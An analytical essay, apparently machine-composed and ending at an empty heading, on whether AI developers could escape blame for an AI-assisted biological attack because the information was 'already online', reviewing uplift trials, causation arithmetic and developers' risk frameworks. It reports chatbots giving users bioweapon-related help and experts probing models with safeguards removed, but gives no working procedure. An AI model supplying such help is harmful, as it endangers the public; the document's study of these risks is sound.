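# The "information was already online" defense after an AI-assisted biological attack

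## What the already-online defense says and what would test it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text. A good deal of that text comes from the public internet, so much of the information a model can give about germs and toxins is already in textbooks, journals or web pages. If someone used a chatbot to prepare a biological attack, meaning the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or of a toxin that an organism makes, the developer could respond, "Our model gave him nothing that he could not have found with a search engine or in published papers."

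The already-online defense is the claim that a model bears no blame for an attack because the information it gave was publicly available elsewhere. OpenAI made this kind of argument in 2026, after a shooting at Florida State University.

The "already online" defense conflates three claims: the information was available, the model made no difference to the attack, and the developer is therefore not responsible. Either of the first two can be true while the one after it is false.

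A chatbot can make a difference even when every fact in its answers was already published. Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to do something that is explained across forty papers. He reads a few, cannot tell which ones matter, and finds that two of them disagree. On his own, he would give up within a month. A chatbot picks out the three papers he needs, puts the steps in order, and tells him which of the two conflicting papers has the mistake.

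If the attacker were instead a trained microbiologist who already knew all of this and would have gone ahead anyway, the chatbot would have made no difference. But if she told the chatbot what she meant to do, the company's monitoring software flagged the conversation, and nobody at the company looked at the flag, many people would still hold the company responsible. They would also blame a shopkeeper who sold poison to a customer after hearing what it was for, even if the shop across the street sold it too.

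A developer can also be free of responsibility when its model did help, for instance if the developer took every reasonable precaution and a determined user got past them. Companies already contest responsibility on grounds other than online availability. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped their criminal case against her, citing insufficient evidence. In similar suits, OpenAI and its competitors have argued that chatbot output is free speech outside product liability law, and have denied that chatbots are directly responsible for users' crimes. A court could accept or reject either argument without checking what was online.

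### Why written instructions are only one barrier

A biological attack generally has four stages. The attacker plans it, acquires materials and equipment, produces the agent, and releases it. If any stage fails, the attack fails. Information matters at every stage but is not enough for any of them, because the attacker also needs a laboratory, suppliers and somewhere to work unnoticed. Experts in a Guardian analysis of October 2026, which Enikos' *MI5* relayed to Greek readers, stressed that such weapons still require considerable scientific knowledge, specialised equipment and access to dangerous biological material.

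Written instructions also do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is elastic, but someone who has never touched dough does not know how that feels, or that his kitchen is too cold, or what to change when the loaf comes out flat. Laboratory work requires many such skills, and people mostly learn them by working beside someone who already has them.

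According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, though the article predicts that AI and synthetic biology will change that. Libraries and search engines were open to them in those years. This history helps a developer because it suggests that information was never the main obstacle. It also weakens the defense, because more people would have succeeded if the public record had been enough. Something else was missing, and pointing to the public record does not show that the model failed to supply it.

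A chatbot might convey tacit knowledge that a written text cannot, even though it also produces only text, because the user can describe what went wrong and get an answer. Much depends on how good that answer is. A SecureBio and RAND analysis of one laboratory trial, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding them back. Wrong advice is a less reassuring obstacle than missing tacit knowledge, because a better model could remove it.

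### Counterfactual uplift, and compared with what

Anyone who says the model made no difference is comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. This comparison is called counterfactual uplift, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of success. If p1 is the chance of success with the model and p0 is the chance without it, uplift can be expressed as a difference, p1 − p0, or a ratio, p1 / p0.

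The difference and the ratio can leave very different impressions. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt an attack, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The difference is one percentage point, which looks minor for any given attacker because he still has a 98% chance of failing. The ratio is 2, and the expected number of successes rises from 10 to 20. A company spokesman would quote the one-point increase and a critic would quote the doubling, and both would be arithmetically correct. No one could tell from the totals which ten of the 20 successful attackers succeeded because of the model.

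Ratios can also mislead in the other direction. A model that raises the chance of success from one in a million to three in a million has tripled it, but across 1,000 attempts that adds only 0.002 expected successes. Estimating the expected harm requires the chance of success with and without the model, and the number of people who try, which the model may also change. If the model makes the project look feasible and another 500 people try, each with a 2% chance of success, expected successes rise to 30, and a per-person comparison would miss the ten that come from the additional people.

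The same arithmetic applies to the four stages. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through planning and, on reaching each later stage, a 40% chance of getting through acquisition, 10% for production and 50% for release. The overall chance of success is then 1%. On these invented figures, perfect help with planning would only double that to 2%, while a model that could rescue failing laboratory work could raise it as much as tenfold by improving production, even if every fact it used were public.

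All of this depends on p0, and p0 depends on the baseline: the resources that the comparison allows the person to have without the model, such as a search engine, published papers or another model. Keep p1 at 2% and change only the baseline, again with invented figures:

| Baseline | p0 | p1 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points | 4 |
| A search engine | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 |
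| A search engine and a rival chatbot | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 1 |

A developer facing blame would naturally cite the bottom row, but every developer could do the same by pointing to the others' models. No single model would then make any difference, even though chatbots as a group would have doubled the number of successful attacks compared with search engines alone.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline before looking at results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. It defines uplift against public tools alone, and its comparison group had internet access through a traditional search engine. It also fixed who counted as a non-expert, which for the biological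 part meant someone with at least one relevant college-level course and no completed degree in the field. The choice of person matters as much as the choice of tools, because a beginner and a doctoral student with the same search engine have very different values of p0.

### The marginal-risk argument of 2024

The scholarly argument behind the defense comes from a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Critics said these models would help people make biological weapons, among other harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) answered in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics must show marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Members of the same group had urged that comparison in an earlier policy brief,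 according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

They say a complete analysis should cover six things. It should identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources, and describe both the risk without open models and the existing defenses. It should also give evidence of the risk that open models add, assess how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state its uncertainties and assumptions.

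Their reason was that researchers were talking past one another, and they took biology as their example. Open models can generate accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. A researcher who looks only at the model's output will find a danger, while one who compares it with what is already online may find nothing new. They wrote that a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia simply duplicates an existing risk. They checked seven published studies of misuse against the six points and judged six of the studies incomplete. The one on biological risk neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of what open models added to it. They also cited two early studies that found no significant gain over the internet, and they suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack.

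It is still fair to ask anyone who says that a model enabled an attack what they are comparing it with. But this question gives a developer a weaker defense than it may seem to. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, not that there was none, and they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They expected the answer to change as models improved. They did not offer a rule for deciding whether to release a model, let alone for assigning blame after a crime.

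Kapoor and colleagues' treatment of faked sexual images is an even bigger problem for the defense. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk from open models, partly because a suitably adapted model makes the job much easier for people without expertise. If ease counts there, a developer needs to explain why it should not count in biology.

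### Assembling public information as help

Gupta and colleagues open with the case against the defense, writing that language models are a worry partly because they may reduce the "time, skill, judgment, or tacit knowledge" that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. On this view, gathering public facts, putting them in order, explaining them and correcting the user's mistakes are all forms of help. People pay driving instructors for such help even though they could buy a book of the rules of the road.

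Explaining a fact lets more people use it. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that experts who reviewed ChatGPT conversations for the Wall Street Journal judged some answers about biological weapons accurate and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology. The original papers may have been public for years, but a reader with that background could not have used them.

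Correction goes further, because it can cast doubt on whether the information was available. When a user asks why his attempt failed, the general principles may be in print, but nobody has published a diagnosis of his attempt. Gupta and colleagues measured this kind of help separately. One group of volunteers planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. They called any improvement "revisionist" uplift, to distinguish it from the "generative" uplift of people who had the model from the start.

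So the fact that the information was available does not imply that the model made no difference. It also doesn't establish how large the difference was, and critics can go beyond the evidence as badly as developers can. Review articles and search engines also gather and order information. Fluent, expert-sounding text may do little for the person who receives it. Gupta and colleagues found expert-level instructions in all four weapons fields, yet confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. A transcript that horrifies a legislator is evidence of what the model produced, but a comparison with the baseline is needed to determine what the model added.

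### No confirmed biological case so far

A search of the news up to early November 2026 found no biological attack in which anyone has established that an AI model helped. Such an attack may still have happened, since investigators may hold evidence they have not published. But official statements also suggest that none has. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said on 13 October 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on biological weapons was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He also gave this form of misuse the most weight.

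*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Antonia Jülich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and heard that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. But in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she described its use of AI as still conventional.

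The biological incidents on record are less clear-cut. OpenAI suspended the accounts behind the conversations that the Wall Street Journal described and did not report them to American law enforcement. Users also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, about making biological weapons. People familiar with those exchanges, whose account Mediafax's *WSJ* relayed, said it was unclear whether the requests were part of real attempts or tests of what the chatbots could do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists in countries it did not name had tried to use Claude for research that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. Enikos also described these cases. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

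The closest thing to a test is an alleged bioterrorism plot that Indian authorities investigated in 2025. Playtech's Romanian article *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice* reports second-hand that the suspects used both internet searches and AI tools to learn about a toxin. Their searches would be a good baseline for judging what the AI tools added, but the article doesn't make clear how useful the tools' answers were.

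## What the uplift trials found, and what they can say about one attacker

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of volunteers a model and the internet, give a control group the internet alone, set both groups the same work and count who succeeds. They use volunteers because nobody can rerun a real attack without the chatbot to see whether it would still have happened. After such an attack, the developer and its critics would both cite these trials within days.

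The trials' results do not agree, so each side would find something to cite. Some trials asked volunteers to write plans, some put them in a laboratory, and one had them answer difficult biology questions at a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing estimates from such different designs.

### Writing a plan

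The early studies seem to favor developers. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4, which could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But RAND had only 15 teams, according to Gupta and colleagues, and its models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is of little use in defending a model released in 2026.

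Gupta and colleagues' own Amazon study is larger and more recent, with 527 volunteers across the four weapon types, about 140 of them in the biological part. Each volunteer wrote a plan for a fictional attacker whose weapon, target and budget the researchers had fixed in advance. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which volunteers had access to the model.

The biological plans did not meet the threshold for material uplift, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. But the threshold was high. At least one score had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people who had the model from the start and for people who used it to revise. Nobody carried out a plan, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The researchers tested an unnamed pre-release model, so the result is hard to apply to any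 particular product.

### Working in a laboratory

By early 2025, models had begun to outperform biologists on written tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That left open whether a beginner could use a model's help to succeed in the laboratory.

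*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they were new to laboratory work but not typical of the general public. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

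For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers spent four hours a day working alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. The volunteers had a stocked laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which volunteers had used a model.

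Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people completed all three tasks, which is too few to tell whether models raised or lowered the success rate.

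The researchers planned the trial around much higher success rates than they saw: 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside forecasters guessed 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed one.

Most of the other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

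Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterward, so it carries less weight than their preregistered measure, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes the result for a general audience as no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks but a positive trend.

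A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons laboratory, had results much more favorable to the model, but it deserves much less weight. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day exercise in getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

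That is a threefold difference, but it is based on four successes. If those four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in when volunteers in either group got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. One more person in each group succeeded on a second try, making the totals four and two, although the paper reports three for the control group. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of whether anyone can measure this kind of uplift, and they do not claim statistical significance.

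### Answering questions at a computer

The most striking results come from a study that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed many hours of work. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants, mostly with non-scientific backgrounds such as English and film, answered written questions, alternating between working with AI models and without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They mostly did one long coding task each, either with models or without.

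Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures in each group. The effect is still large, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no benefit.

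Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they averaged 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts could use the internet but not models. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the two groups differed in time as well as in expertise and access to models.

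The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the latest models at 55% to 61% on the same virology test, about twice the score of the novices who used models. People who used the models more skillfully, or were more willing to copy their answers, could presumably have scored higher.

One of the eight problem sets bears directly on the already-online defense. It was a long virology exercise in which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper at the start. The advantage from using models disappeared on this set. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing over the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise.

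A developer could take this as proof that the published paper was enough. A critic would reply that nobody gives an attacker the right paper, and that finding it is the help he would want. I don't think either side should rely much on this result, because it comes from a single exercise, the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version, and some models refused to answer.

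### Why the bench and the computer disagree

The gap comes from differences in the tasks, not the models. Both of the larger studies used the mid-2025 generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

In the computer study, someone who understood the subject had already written the question, and writing it is a good part of the job. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice it, work out which of his earlier steps might matter, and describe the problem in a question. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about tests built from expert-written questions: experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, while novices often cannot do either.

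Wrong answers also do more damage in the lab than on a computer-based test, where each one loses a single question. In the lab, a wrong choice of material can waste days and ruin every step that depends on it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, volunteers with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to have asked for the right ones.

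People learn part of laboratory work by watching, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the volunteers with models lost some confidence in the models, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this should give little comfort, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the control group managed cell culture in eight weeks with no mentor and no chatbot, although it is supposed to be a skill that people learn from a mentor. This weakens the case for treating inexperience as a safeguard, but it also helps a developer, who can say that people were already learning the skill from the internet.

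Newer models may also give better advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), the SecureBio and RAND analysis mentioned earlier, compares a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. The analysis did not include new laboratory trials with volunteers, so we can only guess how many more people would have finished with the better advice, though it would be surprising if none had.

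### What each side would quote

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already used this defense. When biosecurity experts showed reporters alarming chatbot answers in April 2026, the companies replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). After an attack, a spokesman could add that in the largest laboratory trial, 5.2% of people with chatbots finished, compared with 6.6% of people without them.

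The critics would answer that chatbots made novices four times more accurate and put them ahead of experts. They could add that 89.6% of the participants who had chatbots in that study gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

Both sets of numbers are real, but each speaker would be leaving out an important limitation. The developer's figure is a difference of one person in a trial too small to detect a doubling. The critics' figure is an odds ratio from a study that used on-screen questions and involved no lab work. Together, they suggest that mid-2025 models helped beginners a great deal with desk work. The effect on beginners' lab work was probably positive and probably modest, but its size is very uncertain.

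If the attacker had used a newer model, the developer could rely on the laboratory trial only by arguing that its 2026 product was no more useful for laboratory work than the 2025 one. It would presumably have told its customers that the new product was more useful. Critics might also point out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

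### From a ratio to one person

Suppose everyone agreed on a ratio. What would it imply about the man the police have just arrested?

In the invented example from earlier, 1,000 people attempt an attack and a model raises the number of successes from 10 to 20. If the 10 who would have succeeded without the model still succeed with it, the other 10 succeed only because of it. The chance that a randomly chosen successful attacker needed the model is then 10 out of 20, or 50%.

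This chance is the probability of causation: the chance that a success which occurred with the model would not have occurred without it. With p1 as the success rate with the model and p0 as the rate without it, the share of successes that needed the model is (p1 − p0) / p1. If RR is the ratio p1 / p0, that simplifies to

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR.

A ratio of 2 gives 50%, so "more likely than not" requires a ratio above 2. The trials land on both sides of that line:

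| Result | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, all three core tasks | 0.79 | Formula gives a negative number |
| Laboratory trial, pooled estimate for one task | 1.4 | 29% |
| Laboratory trial, top of the 95% interval | 2.62 | 62% |
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | 3 | 67% |
| Computer-based study | 3.4 | 71% |

Anyone who mistakenly put the odds ratio of 4.16 into the formula would get 76%.

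The negative number in the first row suggests that the assumption may be wrong. A probability cannot be negative, so either the shortfall is due to chance or the model sometimes hurts. The trial gives good reason to think it sometimes does, since wrong advice can spoil an attempt that would otherwise have worked.

When a model helps some people and misleads others, the formula gives only a lower limit on the share of successes that needed the model, and the true share can be much higher. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 would succeed on their own. The model misleads 20 of them into failing but enables 40 others to succeed. Now 70 succeed, the ratio is 1.4, and the formula gives 29%. But 40 of the 70 successes, or 57%, needed the model.

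So a developer's argument that its model gave bad advice is weaker than it sounds. Bad advice lowers the average success rate, but it also means that more of the people who succeeded with the model may have needed it than the average suggests. Even the 0.79 is compatible with all four people who finished with the model having needed it to finish.

### Where courts use the formula

American courts face the same problem in toxic-exposure cases, where a person has an illness that also occurs without the exposure. A tumour, for example, does not show which chemical caused it. Civil courts ask whether the exposure more likely than not caused the illness, and some have interpreted this to require that the exposure more than double the risk.

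A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach to the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). Other courts have been more flexible. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos case, New Jersey's Supreme Court treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence, which an expert could combine with facts about the particular patient.

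If a court applied the stricter approach to a chatbot, the outcome could depend on which trial the judge admitted as evidence, even though neither was designed to decide such a case. The pooled laboratory estimate is below 2, while the computer-based result is above it.

### Why it transfers poorly to an attack

Studies used in drug cases follow people who took the drug and record whether they developed the illness in question, but no uplift trial records whether anyone carries out an attack. Hong and colleagues also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into separate tasks, so their results don't show how much AI would help someone with the whole project.

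The difference could run in either direction. If an attack required three tasks in a row, and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall ratio would be about 2.7 and the probability of causation 64%. But the gains may not compound this way. The researchers used their pooled model to estimate the effect on the three core tasks together and got 1.32, which gives a probability of 24%. If the real obstacle is buying equipment without attracting attention, help with lab work may not matter at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

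Volunteers are also a poor stand-in for attackers. The people in the laboratory trial worked fixed hours for pay and could not study at home or ask another person for help. An attacker might work on nothing else for a year, or have a friend with a biology degree. But he would not start with a stocked laboratory, and he might run into the safety filters that were switched off for the trial.

A probability of causation averaged over a group may not fit anyone in it. If a model raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for 100 capable students and from 1% to 5% for 100 beginners, the probability of causation is 17% for a successful student and 80% for a successful beginner. For the two groups combined it is 22%, which is far too low for the beginners and slightly too high for the students. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices,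 because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no such pattern, but only cell culture had enough successes to test for one.

The ratio also does not measure the effect of any one company's models. Volunteers in both of the larger studies could switch between several developers' models, as many attackers could. A trial that compares access to all of these models with access to none cannot show what would have happened if only one had been unavailable.

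AI models also keep changing, unlike a drug, which is the same compound ten years later, so an old study still applies to it. The laboratory trial ran for only eight weeks, but during it OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model that the researchers had to add. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the models it had tested were already an older generation. An attacker who started work that autumn could have used models that none of the trial's volunteers had used.

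The formula also applies only to an attack that succeeded, and an attempt may well fail. If police find a man with a half-finished culture and months of chatbot conversations, the useful question is how much further he got than he would have without the model. The most relevant result from the laboratory trial is then that more of the people with models got through at 21 of the 22 steps, which is much less favorable to a developer than the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6%.

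## What developers had already written about their models' biological help

After an attack, a developer would have more trouble disputing its own publications than an outside trial, which it could criticize for its small sample or outdated models. For years, AI companies have told legislators, regulators and customers how their models might help someone who wants a biological weapon, and a senator's staff could quickly collect those statements.

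### Testimony to the Senate in 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) directly contradicts the already-online defense. In it, Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that certain steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for six months and found that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. Reuters reported alarm among senators of both parties in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

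The period in which he expected the gap to close ended in July 2026, so any attack from now on would come after it.

Developers can point out that Amodei described the findings only in outline, so outsiders cannot check which steps he meant, and that his forecast applied only if safeguards were missing. OpenAI or Google would say that a competitor's testimony does not bind them. They could also argue that a model is trained mostly on public text, so any information it gives must have been public somewhere. This argument only restates that the information was available, which does not mean that a beginner could have found it or put it together.

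### What OpenAI means by "High"

OpenAI's documents are more useful to an investigator because they define a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework compares this assistance with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

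OpenAI's definition of High is nearly the opposite of the already-online defense. If a model is High, a novice gets help from it that he would not have got from the search engines and papers of 2021, however much he used them. The definition refers to "known" threats, which scientists have already described, so it counts help with published science as dangerous. OpenAI also tracks skill-building and assistance with laboratory work, which a list of public facts leaves out.

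The definition has two gaps that a developer could use in its defense. It does not quantify "meaningful," so a court could not tell from even a confirmed High rating whether the model had doubled anyone's chance of success. OpenAI also wrote the framework for disasters that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After an attack that killed six people, its lawyers could say that the rating did not cover attacks of that size. Critics would reply that a model that can help with a large attack can usually help with a small one too.

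When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology, but that it expected this to change soon. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach High (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High.

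A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was applying safeguards as a precaution. It repeated this wording for GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the cheapest.

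The press sometimes omitted the qualification that the rating was precautionary. In July, Fortune (2025) wrote that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. A senator is unlikely to be more careful after an attack.

### Stronger evidence in 2026

OpenAI's more recent results are harder to describe as purely cautious. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models have identical parameters and differ in what they refuse and who can use them.

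On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. The 15-point difference suggests that Astra could have answered many of the questions it refused.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability the safety training hides. Rosalind scores 85.0% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. With this adjustment, the model passes the High mark on three of four tests. The adjustment probably overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

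Still, these results would make it hard for OpenAI to claim, after an attack with Astra, that the model lacked the knowledge to help. The company would have to show instead that the model's refusals had worked in the attacker's conversations, or that any information it gave him was useless.

For its newest system card, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get non-public sensitive information about biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the experts concluded the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. A developer could quote this in its defense, as evidence that its model adds little to what is already known. But the High threshold concerns known threats, and an attacker with little training would have no reason to invent a new one.

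A developer's sales material may cause it as much trouble as its safety material. Infobae lists Amgen and Moderna among Rosalind's customers and reports that the model's score on tasks contributed by working scientists rose from 44.0% to 61.3% in one version. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2026 paper on biodefense that the capabilities that help scientists also have implications for biological security. A company that sells a model to drug makers as a research assistant will struggle to persuade a jury that the model is only a faster way to look up published information. But those customers are experts, who may get much more out of the model than a beginner would.

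### Why the baseline is 2021

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a 2021 baseline compares a model with the tools people had before chatbots were popular. OpenAI kept that baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law and online by May 2026. In the framework's lowest tier, a model offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts. The second tier has the same definition as High, including the comparison with 2021 tools. OpenAI's example is help that resembles talking to an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to get "via open internet or manuals".

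OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters among its examples for the lowest tier of this scheme. A developer's lawyer could use this, because a transcript full of numbered steps might alarm the public and still fit the company's description of a model that adds very little.

The fixed 2021 date matters because a comparison with current tools would hide the effect of chatbots as a group. By 2026 those tools include OpenAI's own chatbots, so a new model that was no better than the old ones would show zero uplift. The fixed date also prevents a developer from arguing that a rival's chatbot already offered the same help, because that chatbot did not exist in 2021 either.

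But a fixed baseline gets harder to use every year. Hong and colleagues could still block chatbots for their control group. By 2030, though, many volunteers will have learned school biology with a chatbot's help, and blocking chatbots during a study can't undo that. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of better instructional videos and cheaper equipment, which could otherwise make the model look more useful than it was.

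The 2021 baseline is useful for estimating how much riskier AI has made the world, but not for estimating what would have happened if one company had withdrawn one product, since the attacker could have used another chatbot. A developer that rates its models against a 2021 baseline and then defends itself using a 2026 baseline is answering a different question, and it should have to disclose the change.

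OpenAI may yet change the baseline date in its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, and no new text appears to be public. The rewrite followed a cybersecurity incident and may leave the biology rules unchanged. If OpenAI moved the baseline to the present, fewer models would qualify as High, even though their capabilities would be the same.

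### "Publicly available resources"

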